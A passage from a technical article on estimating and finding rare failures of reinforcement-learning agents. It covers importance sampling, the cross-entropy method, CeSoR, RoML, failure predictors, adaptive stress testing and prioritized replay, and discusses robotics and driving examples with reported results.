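| TRPO (policy gradient) | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Choosing the settings actively roughly halved the median cost compared with drawing them at random. It also made bad runs less likely. In the breakage task, a quarter of the runs with random settings ended with a cost above 100, while a quarter of the ALOQ runs ended with a cost above 16.7.

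Paul and colleagues attribute the policy gradient methods' failure to seeing too few rare events, and report that running 10,000 simulations did not help. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because a 5% hazard would occur about 500 times in 10,000 episodes if the arm stayed at the risky angles. But the methods updated the policy after every five episodes, and about 77% of these five-episode batches would contain no breakage. Larger batches might have improved their results. These hazards are also hundreds of times more common than 1 in 10,000.

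In another test, the arm's joints resisted motion by an unknown amount, which the program had to infer from trials, and too much torque broke the joints. A policy designed for the single most probable resistance had an average cost of 28.8 and a very high cost in 4.2% of tests. ALOQ's policy averaged 19.8 and had a very high cost in 0.2% of tests, although it achieved a low cost slightly less often. ALOQ maximizes only the nominal average, so this result shows that a corrected objective can also favor caution if failures are frequent and severe enough.

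The last test used a six-legged robot. Each of four legs independently had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing. ALOQ again found a policy with a much higher expected reward than the version with random settings. A policy trained for damage to the two rear legs also worked well on a real robot.

### Weights over long episodes

OFFER is limited to initial states because multiplying weights across steps causes instability. If the proposal changes the probability of a gust at every step, an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps.

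Moderate oversampling at each step can make calm episodes rare. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the probability of a gust at each step is 0.1% under the nominal distribution and 1% under the proposal. A typical episode sampled from the proposal has ten gusts and a weight of less than one millionth, while an episode without a gust has a weight of about 8,500. Episodes without gusts make up 37% of episodes under the nominal distribution but only about one in 23,000 under the proposal, and the estimate is nearly useless until some of them occur.

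The same problem arises when a program evaluates one policy using episodes that another policy produced, since the weights then multiply ratios of action probabilities. Most remedies come from that setting. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, combine several:

- *Per-decision weights* multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later events cannot have affected it. This adds no bias.
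- *Normalized weights* divide by their sum, as in the table of standard errors.
- *Clipping* caps the weights at some maximum.
- *Short windows* multiply ratios over a stretch of the episode instead of all of it.

When hazards are oversampled, calm episodes have the large weights. Clipping these weights therefore makes hazards count for more than their nominal share, and the result lies somewhere between corrected and uncorrected training.

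Another remedy is to drop the ratios for states that do not affect the return, as *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) does. The methods listed in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) include estimating how much more often each state occurs under one policy than the other, which replaces the long product of ratios with a single ratio. They also include doubly robust estimators, which use a learned prediction of the return so that the weights have to correct only the prediction's errors. A simpler precaution is to keep the two distributions close, so that no ratio is far from one.

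### Estimating the worst case from ordinary episodes

Andam and colleagues use importance sampling in the opposite direction. Their method, Advis, collects ordinary episodes and weights them to estimate how the agent would do under attack. The attack alters the agent's observations. At every step an adversary may shift each sensor reading by up to a fixed amount, and the agent acts on the altered reading. Training proceeds in these steps:

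1. Run complete episodes with the current policy and no attack.
2. For each recorded state, compute bounds on how far any permitted shift could move the policy's output.
3. From these bounds, find a worst-case probability for each recorded action. Actions that turned out better than expected get the lowest probability the bounds allow, and the others get the highest.
4. Divide each worst-case probability by the probability with which the policy chose the action, and multiply these ratios over successive steps.
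5. Use the weighted returns to estimate the return under attack, and add a term to the training objective that rewards a high estimate or penalizes a gap between it and the ordinary return.

The permitted shift starts at zero and reaches full size after 75% of training, which keeps the early ratios moderate. The worst-case probability of each action is chosen separately, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The estimate therefore approximates the return under attack and does not correspond exactly to any single adversary.

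Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five other defenses on three simulated locomotion tasks, each with two million training steps. They attacked every agent with 2,328 trained adversaries, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three tasks, with 4,111 for the half-cheetah (against 4,028 for the best competitor), 1,569 for the hopper (against 1,129) and 2,155 for a two-legged walker (against 1,624). The walker's returns varied so much that Advis's lead there is uncertain, and beyond the worst 2% of attacks another defense did better on average. Without any attack, Advis's hopper scored 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the best competitor. With a similar batch size, Advis took about 40% longer to train than an agent with no defense and about a quarter less time than the next fastest defense.

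Reusing episodes can reveal which of the agent's occasional mistakes would become harmful if altered readings made them more frequent. If the robot sometimes steps too far to the left and stumbles, the recorded episodes contain that stumble, and a larger weight can represent it happening more often. But the ratios involve only the probabilities of actions, because the simulator's own probabilities are the same with and without the attack and cancel out. A gust therefore stays as common as it was in the recorded data.

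Advis satisfies the support condition in theory, because its policies draw actions from a bell curve that gives every action some probability. But a finite batch contains only the actions the robot took and the states it reached. If an attack drove the robot into an unfamiliar posture, it could cause a fall that the estimate would miss because no recorded episode contains it. To find such falls, the trainers would have to run the attack in the simulator.

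## Shifting the sampling toward failures with the cross-entropy method

Engineers can easily oversample gusts if they already know that gusts topple the robot. But often they know only which settings the simulator can vary, and the dangerous combinations of settings depend on the current policy. The *cross-entropy method* searches for these combinations by sampling scenarios, keeping those in which the agent did worst, and moving the proposal distribution toward them.

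### How the method works

The ideal proposal distribution for estimating how often the agent fails would draw only failures, each in proportion to its nominal probability. Since that distribution is unattainable, engineers pick a simpler family, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and the cross-entropy method searches for the member of that family closest to the ideal in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

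A first batch may contain no failures at all, so the usual version, which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) set out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, raises its standard of severity in stages:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, which at the start is the nominal distribution.
2. Run the agent in each one and rank them by severity, for instance by how close the robot came to falling.
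3. Set a cutoff that separates the worst fraction, say 10%. If that cutoff lies beyond the point of failure, use the point of failure instead.
4. Refit the proposal to the scenarios past the cutoff, counting each by its importance weight.
5. Repeat until the cutoff reaches the point of failure.

In symbols, step 4 chooses the parameters φ that maximize Σ wᵢ log q_φ(xᵢ), where the sum covers the scenarios past the cutoff, wᵢ is the importance weight of scenario xᵢ, and q_φ is the proposal. If the proposal is a normal distribution, the maximizing parameters are the weighted mean and variance of those scenarios.

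### A worked example

Suppose that gusts follow a standard normal distribution, with positive values for wind from the left and negative values for wind from the right, and that the robot falls whenever the value exceeds 4. That happens about once in 31,600 draws, so a batch of 1,000 contains a fall only about 3% of the time. If the method keeps the top 10% and holds the variance at one, large batches give these results:

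| Batch | Mean of the proposal | Draws that cause a fall | Cutoff | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 59% | | |

In the third batch, the top 10% starts at 4.60, so the cutoff is capped at 4. The 1,000 draws in the fourth batch give an estimate of the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million draws to match that precision.

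The weights in step 4 keep the proposal near the failures most likely to happen. Without them, the mean would reach 4.64 after the third batch and keep rising with each round, toward gusts far stronger than the robot will ever encounter.

The example works because a gust of 2 brings the robot closer to falling than a gust of 1 does. If the simulator reported only whether the robot fell, all the gusts in nearly every first batch would get the same score, and the method would have no basis for shifting the sampling toward stronger ones.

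### Losing a second failure region

Suppose the robot also falls when the value is below −4.5, a strong gust from the right. This happens about once in 294,000 draws and accounts for roughly 10% of all falls. Under the final proposal, centered at 4.23, the probability of such a gust is less than one in 10¹⁷. No batch of realistic size will contain one, even though the support condition holds because a normal distribution gives every value some probability. The estimated failure probability is therefore about 10% too low, and an agent trained on these draws would practice bracing only against wind from the left.

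The search tends to stop sampling the weaker side early. If severity measures how close the robot came to falling in either direction, the worst 100 of the first 1,000 gusts include about 74 from the left and 26 from the right, which gives a refitted mean of 0.80. A second batch of 1,000 centered at 0.80 has about a 70% chance of containing no gust from the right among its worst 100. If that happens, the mean jumps to about 2.45, and later batches are very unlikely to reach the right side.

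Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem when they extended the method to sequences of disturbances in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. On a long walk, the most dangerous moment for a push depends on how the robot is already leaning. They therefore made the proposal a policy, a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a probability distribution for the next disturbance. The cutoff rises gradually, as before.

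Their test system was a controller that balances an upright pendulum while random torques disturb it at each of 20 steps. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and under the nominal distribution it falls in about one episode out of 51,000. Each method had 50,000 episodes in which to estimate that probability. The average errors over ten runs, as a percentage of the true value, were:

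| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 103% | | |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| State-dependent, trained by policy gradient | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| State-dependent, trained by value learning | 56% | 30% | 34% |

A single proposal tended to find only one direction of fall, so its estimate missed about half of the failures. For the policy gradient version, the errors varied by only about two percentage points between runs, so comparing repeated runs would not have revealed that the estimate was wrong by a factor of two.

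With two proposals, the program assigned each sampled episode to the proposal more likely to have produced it, then refitted each proposal to the episodes assigned to it. One proposal came to produce mostly falls to the left and the other mostly falls to the right. The value-learning version gained less, probably because each of its proposals covered both directions. Corso and colleagues report that in early trials both state-dependent versions failed when each disturbance consisted of many numbers.

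Two proposals were the right number for a pendulum, but engineers seldom know how many separate ways a system can fail. Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, start with a larger population and refit each member separately. They weight each scenario by its nominal probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals. A draw far from the other proposals therefore gets a large weight, which tends to keep the population spread out. On a two-variable engineering problem whose failure condition has four parts, 25 proposals estimated the failure probability with an error of about 2%, compared with 66% for an older method that resampled from the whole population at once. However, failures in that problem occurred about once in 450 draws, and 25 proposals can cover most of a two-variable space.

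### A search over hundreds of variables

In the worked example, the final proposal produces falls more than 18,000 times as often as the nominal distribution. Gains in realistic simulators have been much smaller. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a two-kilometer stretch of highway with the tested car and five others. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on a California highway, and used these networks to define the nominal distribution of traffic. The proposal could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers in the network that drove the other cars. They measured severity by the shortest time to collision during the run.

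The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. It moved the other cars to box in the tested car, made the cars behind it about 20% faster, and made lane changes and hard braking more frequent. O'Kelly and colleagues let the mean of each of the 404 numbers move by at most 0.01, partly to keep the other drivers believable and partly because importance weights become numerically unstable with so many variables.

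Whether the method saved simulations overall depended on how many the search used. For a driving policy based on laser range measurements, the rarest class of event had a probability of around one in 80,000. After the search, 100,000 simulations from the learned proposal estimated it with a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 per million for 100,000 ordinary simulations. But the search itself had used 500,000 simulations, and 600,000 ordinary ones would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million. For a second policy, which drove from camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings tuned on the first, and the search took only 20,000 simulations. With 50,000 simulations each, the standard error for the rarest class was 18 per million using the learned proposal and 46 per million using ordinary sampling, so the method saved simulations even counting the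 search.

The severity score also affected which accidents the method found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the center of the car, so a sideswipe scored as more severe than a front or rear collision, and the most extreme events included many sideswipes.

### CeSoR: moving the proposal during training

O'Kelly and colleagues tested finished driving policies and did not train them. CeSoR, the algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on risk-averse learning, runs the cross-entropy method while the agent learns. It combines this with their remedy for "blindness to success", the gradual lowering of the CVaR fraction. With the usual settings, each update has these steps:

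1. Draw 80 scenarios from the nominal distribution and 320 from the current proposal, and run the policy once in each.
2. Use the 80 nominal episodes to estimate the return that marks the worst fraction α under nominal conditions.
3. Refit the proposal to the episodes below that return. If they make up less than a fifth of the batch drawn from the proposal, use a higher cutoff that includes a fifth.
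4. Update the policy on the episodes below a second cutoff, which starts at 100% of nominal episodes and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training.

Importance weights correct both the refit and the policy update for the shifted sampling. The nominal episodes let the program detect when the hazards change as the agent improves. In the guarded maze described earlier, where a guard sometimes penalizes the agent for taking the short route, the sampler first made guards more frequent and their penalties larger. Once the agent had learned the long route, guards no longer affected its return, and the sampler drifted back to the nominal distribution.

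The maze results, with α at 5%, show how much the combination mattered:

| Training | Average return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average return only | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the goal, even though at one point in its training about half the episodes in a batch took the long route. Greenberg and colleagues also tested the two parts of CeSoR separately. With cross-entropy sampling alone, the agent failed in the same way as the standard one. With the gradual schedule alone, its training used the successful episodes, but it settled on the short route because the early updates gave too little weight to the guard.

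It is less obvious how the sampling restores caution in those early updates. Exact importance weights would cancel the effect of sampling extra guards, leaving an objective that favors the short route. But Greenberg and colleagues limit every weight to between 0.2 and 5, which probably gives the guards more influence than their original frequency would.

In a driving game with α at 1%, the agent had to follow an erratic car as closely as it could for 30 seconds. The leading car chose a new action every 1.5 seconds and braked hard with probability 0.2% each time. CeSoR lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines. Its agent kept a longer distance and avoided the rare collisions of the risk-neutral agent, which was trained on average return. The standard CVaR agent did worse in the tail than the risk-neutral agent.

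The third task was renting computer servers to handle user requests, which surged about once in 72 one-hour episodes. CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more during a surge, while the standard CVaR agent paid for eight all the time. Compared with training on average return, CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 44% and raised the average cost by only 7%. Its CVaR cost was also 17% lower than the standard CVaR agent's. Sampling was difficult in this task because the sampler could adjust only the rate of surges, and a rate high enough to put one in most episodes also puts several in some. When Greenberg and colleagues refitted the sampler to the worst 30% of episodes instead of a smaller share, it did not move away from the nominal distribution.

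None of these hazards was very rare. The guard appeared in 20% of episodes, a hard brake in about 4%, and a surge in a little over 1%, so a nominal batch of 400 would usually contain several of each. The nominal episodes in every batch are also unlikely to help the sampler recover a failure region it has lost. Over 500 updates, there are 40,000 of these draws, with only about a 13% chance that any includes a gust below −4.5. They would help sooner if moderate gusts from the right already made the robot stumble. Once the robot could withstand wind from the left, those stumbles would be among its worst episodes, and the sampler could move toward gusts from the right.

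CeSoR cannot introduce a hazard that the nominal distribution excludes, because Greenberg and colleagues require the proposal distribution to have the same support as the nominal one. This requirement keeps the importance weights finite, and their proof that training converges assumes it.

### RoML: agents that adapt to many tasks

Some agents have to adapt to conditions they aren't told about, as when a delivery robot might have to work out from its first few steps how slippery the pavement is. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent on many such tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) applies the cross-entropy method to the choice of tasks. The resulting method, RoML (robust meta-reinforcement learning), has as its objective CVaR over tasks, which is the agent's average return on the worst fraction α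 of them.

Most modern algorithms reduce noise by comparing each return with a learned prediction. In ordinary CVaR training, this comparison biases the policy update and can reverse its direction, because changing the policy changes the probability of the worst episodes. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues prove that the bias disappears when CVaR is applied to tasks instead of episodes, because the probability of a task does not depend on the policy. RoML can therefore be added to existing meta-learning algorithms.

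Each round draws tasks from the proposal, trains the agent on all of them, and refits the proposal to the tasks with the lowest returns. RoML uses importance weights for the refit but not for the agent's update, so the update doesn't correct for the oversampling of low-return tasks. If the proposal matched the worst 5% of tasks exactly, the unweighted average return over its draws would be the CVaR at 5%, which is the stated target for how much caution the oversampling adds.

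On a map where the short route crosses a slippery bridge over an abyss, VariBAD, a standard meta-learning algorithm, took the bridge and occasionally fell. With RoML added, it took the long route. In 18 further comparisons on simulated walking and running robots, whose goals, body mass or other properties varied between tasks, RoML raised the CVaR at 5% every time. The largest relative improvement was about 17%, for a half-cheetah of varying mass, while in one comparison the CVaR rose only from 1,140 to 1,141. The average return rose in only five of the 18 comparisons.

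A simpler version, which drew tasks at random and trained on the worst 5%, failed to learn any of the half-cheetah problems, possibly because so few tasks remained for each update. It scored 38 on the varying-mass problem, where RoML scored 1,259. RoML also did much worse when its designers replaced the cross-entropy sampler with a naive adversarial one, so oversampling hard tasks was not enough by itself.

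RoML also has trouble when failures lie in separate regions. Its designers point out that a proposal distribution with a single peak can oversample hard tasks only around that peak. A robot that struggles both when very light and when very heavy could get extra practice at just one extreme.

### Later work on using every episode

Other recent methods make better use of the episodes that ordinary sampling provides. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode in a CVaR update but limits how much a high return can count. It reports better results than existing methods on established risk-averse benchmarks. Like the percentile term in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* and the fitted loss curve of Pérez Mendoza and Godin, it changes only the calculation after sampling. It therefore addresses the waste of data that motivated CeSoR, but does not search for dangerous scenarios.

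## Finding the failures of an agent that seldom fails

The cross-entropy method needs failures or near misses to learn from, and a good agent produces few of either. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and the only signal was whether it fell. They estimated that fitting a proposal distribution to this agent's own falls would take well over 300,000 episodes, more than were used to train it.

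Earlier versions of the humanoid fell much more often than the finished agent, and their falls were already on record. Uesato and colleagues used these records to predict where the finished agent would fall, a method they call the *continuation approach*.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The approach has four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the program was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
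2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often. For the humanoid, this left the last 200,000.
3. Train a neural network, the *failure predictor*, to estimate the probability of failure from the other three items.
4. Draw 10,000 starting poses from the nominal distribution, and run the finished agent only from the pose with the highest predicted probability of failure. Repeat with new draws until it fails.

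Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain why an earlier agent's failures can help find those of the final agent. In the model, the probability of failure is g(x)h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of starting conditions x and h(θ) is the general weakness of agent θ. If an earlier agent fails a thousand times as often as the final one, its episodes supply a thousand times as many examples for learning g. The final agent's h remains hard to estimate, but it multiplies every score equally, so it does not change which starting conditions rank highest.

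They tested five agents on each of two tasks, standing without falling and driving around a simulated race track without hitting a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets:

| Task | Failure predictor | Random testing | Replaying training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no failures found |
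| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

For the median humanoid, even 300,000 random tests would have about a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train. The search draws all its candidates from the nominal distribution, so it can find rare hazards but not hazards that the distribution excludes.

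### Estimating how often the agent fails

The predictor can also supply a proposal distribution for importance sampling. If p(x) is again the nominal probability and f(x) is now the probability that the agent fails from starting conditions x, the proposal with the lowest variance is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x).

The square root appears because chance events after the start also affect the outcome. The variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest for this choice of q. If each start either always or never led to failure, f would be one or zero, and the proposal would draw only starts that lead to failure.

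Suppose that 1% of starting poses lead to a fall 10% of the time, and the rest lead to a fall once in 100,000 episodes. Under the square-root rule, about half of all episodes start from the dangerous poses, and random testing needs about 26 times as many episodes to reach the same precision. Drawing poses in proportion to f itself would make 99% of draws dangerous, but the estimate would be no more precise than with random testing, because falls from safe poses would be extremely rare in the sample and each would carry 10,000 times the weight of a fall from a dangerous pose.

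In practice, f is only the predictor's estimate. The program draws poses from the nominal distribution, accepting each with probability √f, until it accepts one. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. In driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

They also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate had not fallen steadily over training, and the final version would have been a poor choice. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to failures being rare in training, which puts little pressure on the agent to reduce them further.

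### Whether strong agents fail like weak ones

The continuation approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its predecessors. Replaying old failures gives a first indication of whether this is true. For the median humanoid, replay found a fall in about a tenth as many episodes as random testing, but one of the five humanoids passed every replay. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) also reports that well-trained agents generally pass replays of their training failures. An agent can learn to handle particular starting conditions and still fail in similar ones.

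A larger test comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, who reran thousands of logged scenarios with the final agent. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright, and driving a simulated car called DonkeyCar from camera images. Their counts imply these approximate shares:

| Task | Logged failures that the final agent passed | Final agent's failures logged as passes |
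|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% |
| DonkeyCar | 38% | 44% |

More than half of the humanoid's final failures came from starting positions that an earlier version had handled. This seems to count against the assumption, but part of the change may be chance. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) points out that agents take random exploratory actions during training. Some logged failures may result from those actions. A starting position that causes a fall half the time can also change from pass to fail even if the agent hasn't changed.

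A better test of the assumption is whether a predictor trained on the old outcomes still scores the final agent's failures above its successes. Xu, Wang and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure outranks a randomly chosen success, which is 50% for guessing. For a standard predictor on the humanoid task, it was 70.5% with the old outcomes and 71.0% with the new ones. Their own predictor, which simulates how the episode would unfold, scored 80.6% and 80.2%. So the dangerous regions seem to have lasted even though many individual outcomes changed. But these agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the rerun scenarios, so the result may not carry over to an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

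Even a predictor that ranks failures fairly well may find few new ones. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, starts from a recorded failure and repeatedly alters the scenario to raise its predicted probability of failure. This found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of ranking random draws. But a search that starts from known failures can return to them, so Xu, Wang and colleagues counted only failures absent from the training log. With a single standard predictor and 50 tests, altering recorded failures found 4.8 new failures in parking, and ranking random draws found 2.0. On the humanoid task, the two methods found 10.8 and 11.6 respectively. In DonkeyCar, they found 5.7 and 4.2, while 50 random tests would find about six if random tracks failed as often as the rerun tracks.

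### When a new kind of failure appears late

Suppose the robot adopts a faster gait near the end of training and now trips from some poses that it handled easily with earlier gaits. The log contains almost no failures from those poses, so the predictor gives them low scores. A search that runs only the highest-scoring pose out of 10,000 will almost never try them.

The failure-rate estimate can miss them too. In the earlier example, the square-root rule draws each supposedly safe pose half as often as the nominal distribution does. If the new failure comes from one pose in 100,000, it will appear about once in 200,000 draws, and an estimate based on 15,000 episodes will miss it 93% of the time. The results would give no sign that a failure was missed. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimator covered the important failures because its results quickly approached the true rate, but they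 knew that rate from 20 million random humanoid episodes, which engineers normally won't have.

They suggest two precautions. The first is to run random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing and helps if the new failure is common enough for random tests to find. The second, which they used for the humanoid, is a predictor that raises its estimate for poses far from anything in the log. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not in this example, where the poses are familiar and only the agent's response to them has changed.

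### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

A predictor based on starting conditions also leaves everything that happens later in the episode to chance. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses the disturbances at every step, such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats this choice as a reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed, and a second learner looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes it fail.

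The requirement that the sequence be probable matters because some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the probability of a sequence x₁, …, x_T is the product of the probabilities p(xₜ | sₜ), where sₜ is the state at step t. The search therefore maximizes

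Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the sequence ending in failure.

Engineers must supply the probabilities but do not need to know how the tested system works. One version of the method only requires control of the simulator's random number generator. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and runs more simulations on the promising branches. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found failures that were more likely to occur, using less computation.

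Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched encounters between two or three aircraft for near collisions and reported the results to the development team. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, using a differential version of the method that simulates two systems side by side and looks for a likely sequence in which only one fails. Comparing a finished agent with an earlier version of itself in the same way would directly target failures that appeared late in training, which the continuation approach is most likely to miss.

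Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur. It can also keep finding the same kind of failure. When Corso and colleagues applied it to their pendulum, it mostly found falls to one side.

### Estimating crash probabilities step by step

*Accelerated Policy Evaluation*, or APE, also controls the disturbances at each step, but its aim is to estimate the probability of failure. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, have the program learn v(s), the probability that an episode now in state s will end in a crash. After each step it makes two updates:

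1. Multiply the next state's estimated crash probability (or one, if the car has crashed) by the disturbance's importance weight, and move v(s) toward the result.
2. Set the probability of drawing that disturbance again to its nominal probability times v(next state)/v(s), with a small minimum.

A disturbance that triples the risk of a crash thus becomes three times as likely. If v were exact and the agent's actions were deterministic, each step's weight would be v(s)/v(next state). Along a path that ends in a crash, these ratios multiply to v(starting state), which is the crash probability. Every sampled path would end in a crash and have this same weight, so the estimate would have no variance. Xu, Huang and colleagues proved that the method approaches this ideal when states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

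For larger problems, APE approximates both v and the disturbance probabilities. In its hardest test, a car turned left across the path of another car, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. APE's estimates settled after about 1,000 episodes, and its learned disturbances caused crashes in 75% of episodes, mostly by making the other car accelerate early. Ordinary testing would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

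APE's errors make the savings less impressive. Over five runs, its estimates were too high by 1.08 per million on average, with a standard deviation of 2.88 per million, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Always estimating zero would have given a smaller typical error, though it would be dangerous. A version of the cross-entropy method did estimate a probability near zero even though it produced many crashes, and Xu, Huang and colleagues suspect that it found only some of the ways to crash. To find APE's first crashes in this test, the researchers also had to start it with more variable driving by the other car than the nominal distribution contains.

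### Feeding failures back into training

A search that finds a fall every 33 episodes could produce about 3,000 falls in 100,000 episodes, compared with an expected one in ordinary training. Engineers can add the scenarios that led to those falls to the training distribution, train the agent further, and search again.

The studies that developed these searches provide little evidence about how well training on the resulting scenarios works. Uesato and colleagues proposed it but did not try it with their failure predictor, and Xu, Huang and colleagues left it to future work. Uesato and colleagues did cut their driving agents' failure rate roughly 20-fold by training them on tracks with sharper turns than the nominal ones. They designed those tracks by hand, so the result supports training on harder scenarios but does not test whether a failure predictor would choose useful ones.

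*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares two ways of collecting extra training data for an indoor navigation system. One was to group the system's recorded failures by type and collect more demonstrations where it tended to fail, such as near featureless walls and thin objects. Further training on 40,000 samples collected this way reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number collected uniformly reduced it only to 34%. However, this system learned from demonstrations and failed almost half the time at the start. An agent that already fails only once in 100,000 episodes might gain much more or much less.

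Further training can also damage behavior that already worked. *RADIUM* (2024) therefore looks for new policy parameters θ that do well on n predicted failures while staying close to the original parameters θ₀. In its simplest form, the method minimizes

(1/n) Σ max(0, J(θ, φᵢ) − J*) + ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where J(θ, φᵢ) is the cost in failure scenario φᵢ and J* is the highest acceptable cost. A scenario stops contributing once its cost is acceptable, and the last term discourages large changes to the policy. Sampling a varied set of repaired policies worked better in practice than following the gradient to a single one. After any such repair, the old failure records describe a policy that no longer exists, so engineers need to test the new one again and update the predictor with the results.

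## Replaying past failures

Once training or a search has produced a failure, the program can reuse it repeatedly, either by updating the agent on a stored record of a single step or by rerunning the whole scenario with the current agent. A stored step shows what an earlier policy did and what followed, while a rerun shows what the current policy does.

### Replaying single steps from memory

Many value-learning programs record each step's state, action, reward and next state as a *transition*. They store these transitions in a *replay buffer* and update the agent on random batches from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) started from a standard program for Atari video games, which stores the latest million transitions and uses each about eight times before newer ones replace it. The program samples transitions uniformly, so a rare event is as rare in the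 updates as it was in the game.

Schaul and colleagues instead replay a transition more often if the agent predicted it badly. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the agent had assigned to the current state. The probability of replaying transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε.

The small constant ε keeps every probability above zero, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. A variant sets pᵢ to one divided by the transition's rank, which limits the influence of extreme errors. New transitions enter with the highest priority because their errors are still unknown. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same formulas to train language and vision-language models.

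To correct for the uneven sampling, the program multiplies each update by

wᵢ = (1 / (N·P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions, and then divides all weights by the largest. The exponent β starts at 0.4 or 0.5 and reaches 1 at the end of training.

Suppose the transition in which the robot falls has an error of 1 and all others have an error of 0.01. With α = 0.6, the program replays the fall about 16 times as often as any other transition. At β = 0.4, the fall's weight is about a third of the others', so it influences the updates about five times as much as it would under uniform sampling. At β = 1, the weight cancels the oversampling. By the end of training, prioritized replay gives the agent more practice on the fall without making the agent's objective more cautious.

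On 57 Atari games, prioritized replay raised the median score from 111% to 128% of a human player's and roughly doubled the speed of learning. In a smaller experiment more relevant to rare events, Schaul and colleagues trained a program to recognize handwritten digits after removing 99% of the training examples for five of the ten digits. Prioritized sampling without the correction made fewer errors than uniform sampling and came close to the performance of a program set to weight the rare digits 100 times as heavily.

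Prediction error measures surprise, which is an imperfect sign of danger. If the agent correctly predicts its own fall, the error is small even though the fall does just as much harm. Pleasant surprises also count as much as unpleasant ones. A reward that varies at random keeps producing large errors that no training can remove, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledge. Their Atari program also clipped every reward and error to between −1 and 1, so a penalty of −10,000 would have counted no more than −1.

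### Keeping failures in a separate buffer

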